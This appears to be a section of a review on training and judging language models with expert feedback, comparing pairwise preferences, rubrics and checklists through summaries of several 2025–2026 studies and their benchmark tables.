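For ranking models on legal documents, comparing still looks like the better choice, because it took less than half the time and was at least as accurate. It is less clear whether this holds elsewhere. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human comparisons of answers to science questions agreed with a model's rubric scores in 69 of the 72 cases where both picked a winner. That study compared an untrained model with a trained one, so the differences between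 their answers were probably much easier to see.

Rubrics also have an advantage when answers look good but omit something important. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) found that three models nearly always got the format and style right (87.5–100%) but met only 28.5–44.8% of the criteria for reasoning and safety. It argues that comparisons would have missed these omissions, though it didn't collect any to check. This is plausible because if two answers both fail to mention the kidneys, a vote between them doesn't record the omission.

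### Training on checklists or reward models

A form of feedback that ranks answers well may not be the best one to train on. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests this fairly directly, although no experts took part. For each of 130,000 user requests, Qwen2.5-72B read answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then graded two new answers on every item. For items that code can check, such as the number of commas, a program's result made up half the grade. The answer with the higher weighted average was marked as preferred. The researchers discarded the pairs that differed least and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on the rest.

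For comparison, two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, chose the preferred answers instead. The training method was the same, so the main difference was how those answers were chosen.

| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format rules, strict scoring) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| InFoBench (detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
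| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

The title overstates the results. Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether a model follows explicit instructions, and a checklist spells those instructions out. On open-ended requests, Skywork did slightly better on one test and much better on the other. Checklists were the only method that never made the model worse, which may matter more to a developer than the best score on any one test.

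The checklists were also worse at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of this ability, they picked the right answer 71.4% of the time, against 93.0% for Skywork. So accuracy in choosing between answers, which *JudgmentBench* measures, is an imperfect guide to how well a signal works in training.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a model on medical tasks, first with rubrics that combined several generators' drafts, then with an added reward based on comparing answers in pairs. Adding this reward hardly changed the average medical score (from 51.5 to 51.8), but the average on general tests rose from 63.0 to 74.3. Nearly all of that rise came from a 30-point gain on IFEval, where the combined rubrics had done worse than rubrics from a single generator. The comparisons may therefore have reversed a loss caused by the rubrics, without adding medical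 knowledge.

None of these experiments trained one model on experts' preferences and another on experts' rubrics for the same tasks. Gunjal and colleagues' medical study compared physicians' rubrics with plain scores, not with preferences. Yang and colleagues say their data would allow this comparison in law, but they didn't run it.

### Using comparisons to write rubrics

Developers can combine comparisons with a rubric, most simply by using the comparisons to set the rubric's weights. Suppose the pharmacist prefers answer B to "Ask your pharmacist first. Paracetamol may be safer." Both send the user to a pharmacist and neither gives a dose. They differ in that B names the kidney risk and the other answer names a safer painkiller, so the kidney criterion must have the larger weight. Each further preference can narrow the range of possible weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested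 this with raters' choices from MultiPref. If no set of weights fits all of a rater's preferences, the rater isn't simply adding up points, perhaps because some criteria matter only in combination. Weights that do fit still need checking against new preferences.

Comparisons can also guide the choice of criteria, as they did for Sun and colleagues. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for any question. The model received a reward of +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it didn't, with smaller adjustments for format and general quality. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has the same aim, but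 alternates between training the rubric writer and training the grader.

Lv and colleagues' rubrics picked the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 and 48.8%, about chance, for a general rubric written by people. A better model could exceed the 71.4% that the team treats as a practical ceiling. That figure is the rate at which two experts agreed, but the correct answers in this test were majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than single votes.

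The learned rubrics were also more useful in training. Language models scored a research agent at 41.8 before training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. The study included no agent trained directly on the experts' preferences, so it doesn't show whether turning those preferences into rubrics works better than using them directly.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept experts involved for longer in *ClinAlign*. Physicians compared 7,034 pairs of medical answers, again with three votes per pair. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to explain each majority choice, one physician suggested changes, and a second had to approve them. Training Qwen3-4B on the unrevised drafts raised its HealthBench score from 40.6 to 46.9, while training it on the revised rubrics raised the score to 51.0. But the model trained on the drafts scored higher on a separate test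 of safety and ethics (85.3 against 81.7).

The physicians' work was cheap: it took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or just over $2 per question. If those hours include the votes, at least five physicians read each question in a combined 5.4 minutes, or about a minute each, which left them little time to notice what a tidy rubric leaves out.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover every trick the model will learn. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. The starting rubrics were written by people, including specialists in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, whose rubrics averaged 18 criteria.

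1. The current model writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of the model writes another eight.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads the answers in pairs, one from each version, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the differences that matter into new criteria with weights, and merges any that overlap. About eight remain.
4. A model grader scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

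Suppose the model being trained has started to produce the false claim that a large glass of water removes the danger of ibuprofen, which the pharmacist's rubric can't penalise. The earlier version doesn't produce this claim, so o3-mini could detect the difference and add the criterion "doesn't claim that water removes the risk". The comparison is only used to find differences, so nobody has to vote on which answer is better.

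Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in each training update is then at most a constant times the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers this limit, but the result does not cover the effect of adding wrong ones.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The ranges cover two variants, in which the earlier version comes either from the start of training or from just before the current update.

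| Training signal | Experts' criteria | GPQA (science questions) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Machine-written rubrics | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 41.4–41.5 | 37.6–38.1 | 54.0–55.0 |

The first two columns show scores for models trained on the specialists' prompts, and the last column shows scores for models trained on everyday prompts. On the specialists' own criteria, most of the improvement over the human rubrics came from simply adding more criteria. Drawing those criteria from pairs contributed only about half a point, but it made a clearer difference on the other two tests.

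The method cannot detect information missing from all the answers, which matters in medicine. The instructions forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge, so every criterion has to come from something in one of the answers. If neither version of the model ever mentions the kidneys, comparing their answers will not reveal the omission, and a pharmacist will have to supply the criterion.

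Expert comparisons can also be a final check on a model trained with rubrics. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts compared answers from two such models without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained with the paper's new method on 72 of 100 medical questions and 79 of 100 legal and financial ones. These comparisons don't depend on the rubric, so they can reveal when a model's rubric score has risen but its answers haven't improved.

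None of these comparisons includes error diagnosis. The closest evidence is from Freitag and colleagues, who found that professionals ranked translations almost identically whether they marked errors or gave plain scores. The table below lists error diagnosis alongside the other two forms. The times in it come from studies of quite different tasks.

| Form | What it records | Expert's time | What somebody can check later | Typical failure |
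|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Which of two answers is better | About 2 minutes for two legal documents, over an hour for some professional work | Only the choice, unless the expert adds a reason | Rewards length, polish or flattery |
| Error diagnosis | What is wrong, where, how badly and why | 30–40 minutes for an agent's trace, before checking | Each error and its explanation | Overlooks omissions, or accepts a model's false alarms |
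| Rubric | Which stated criteria an answer meets | About 5 minutes to apply to a legal document, plus the time to write it | Each criterion, weight and verdict | Ignores whatever the writer left out, and rewards answers that cover more but say it less accurately |
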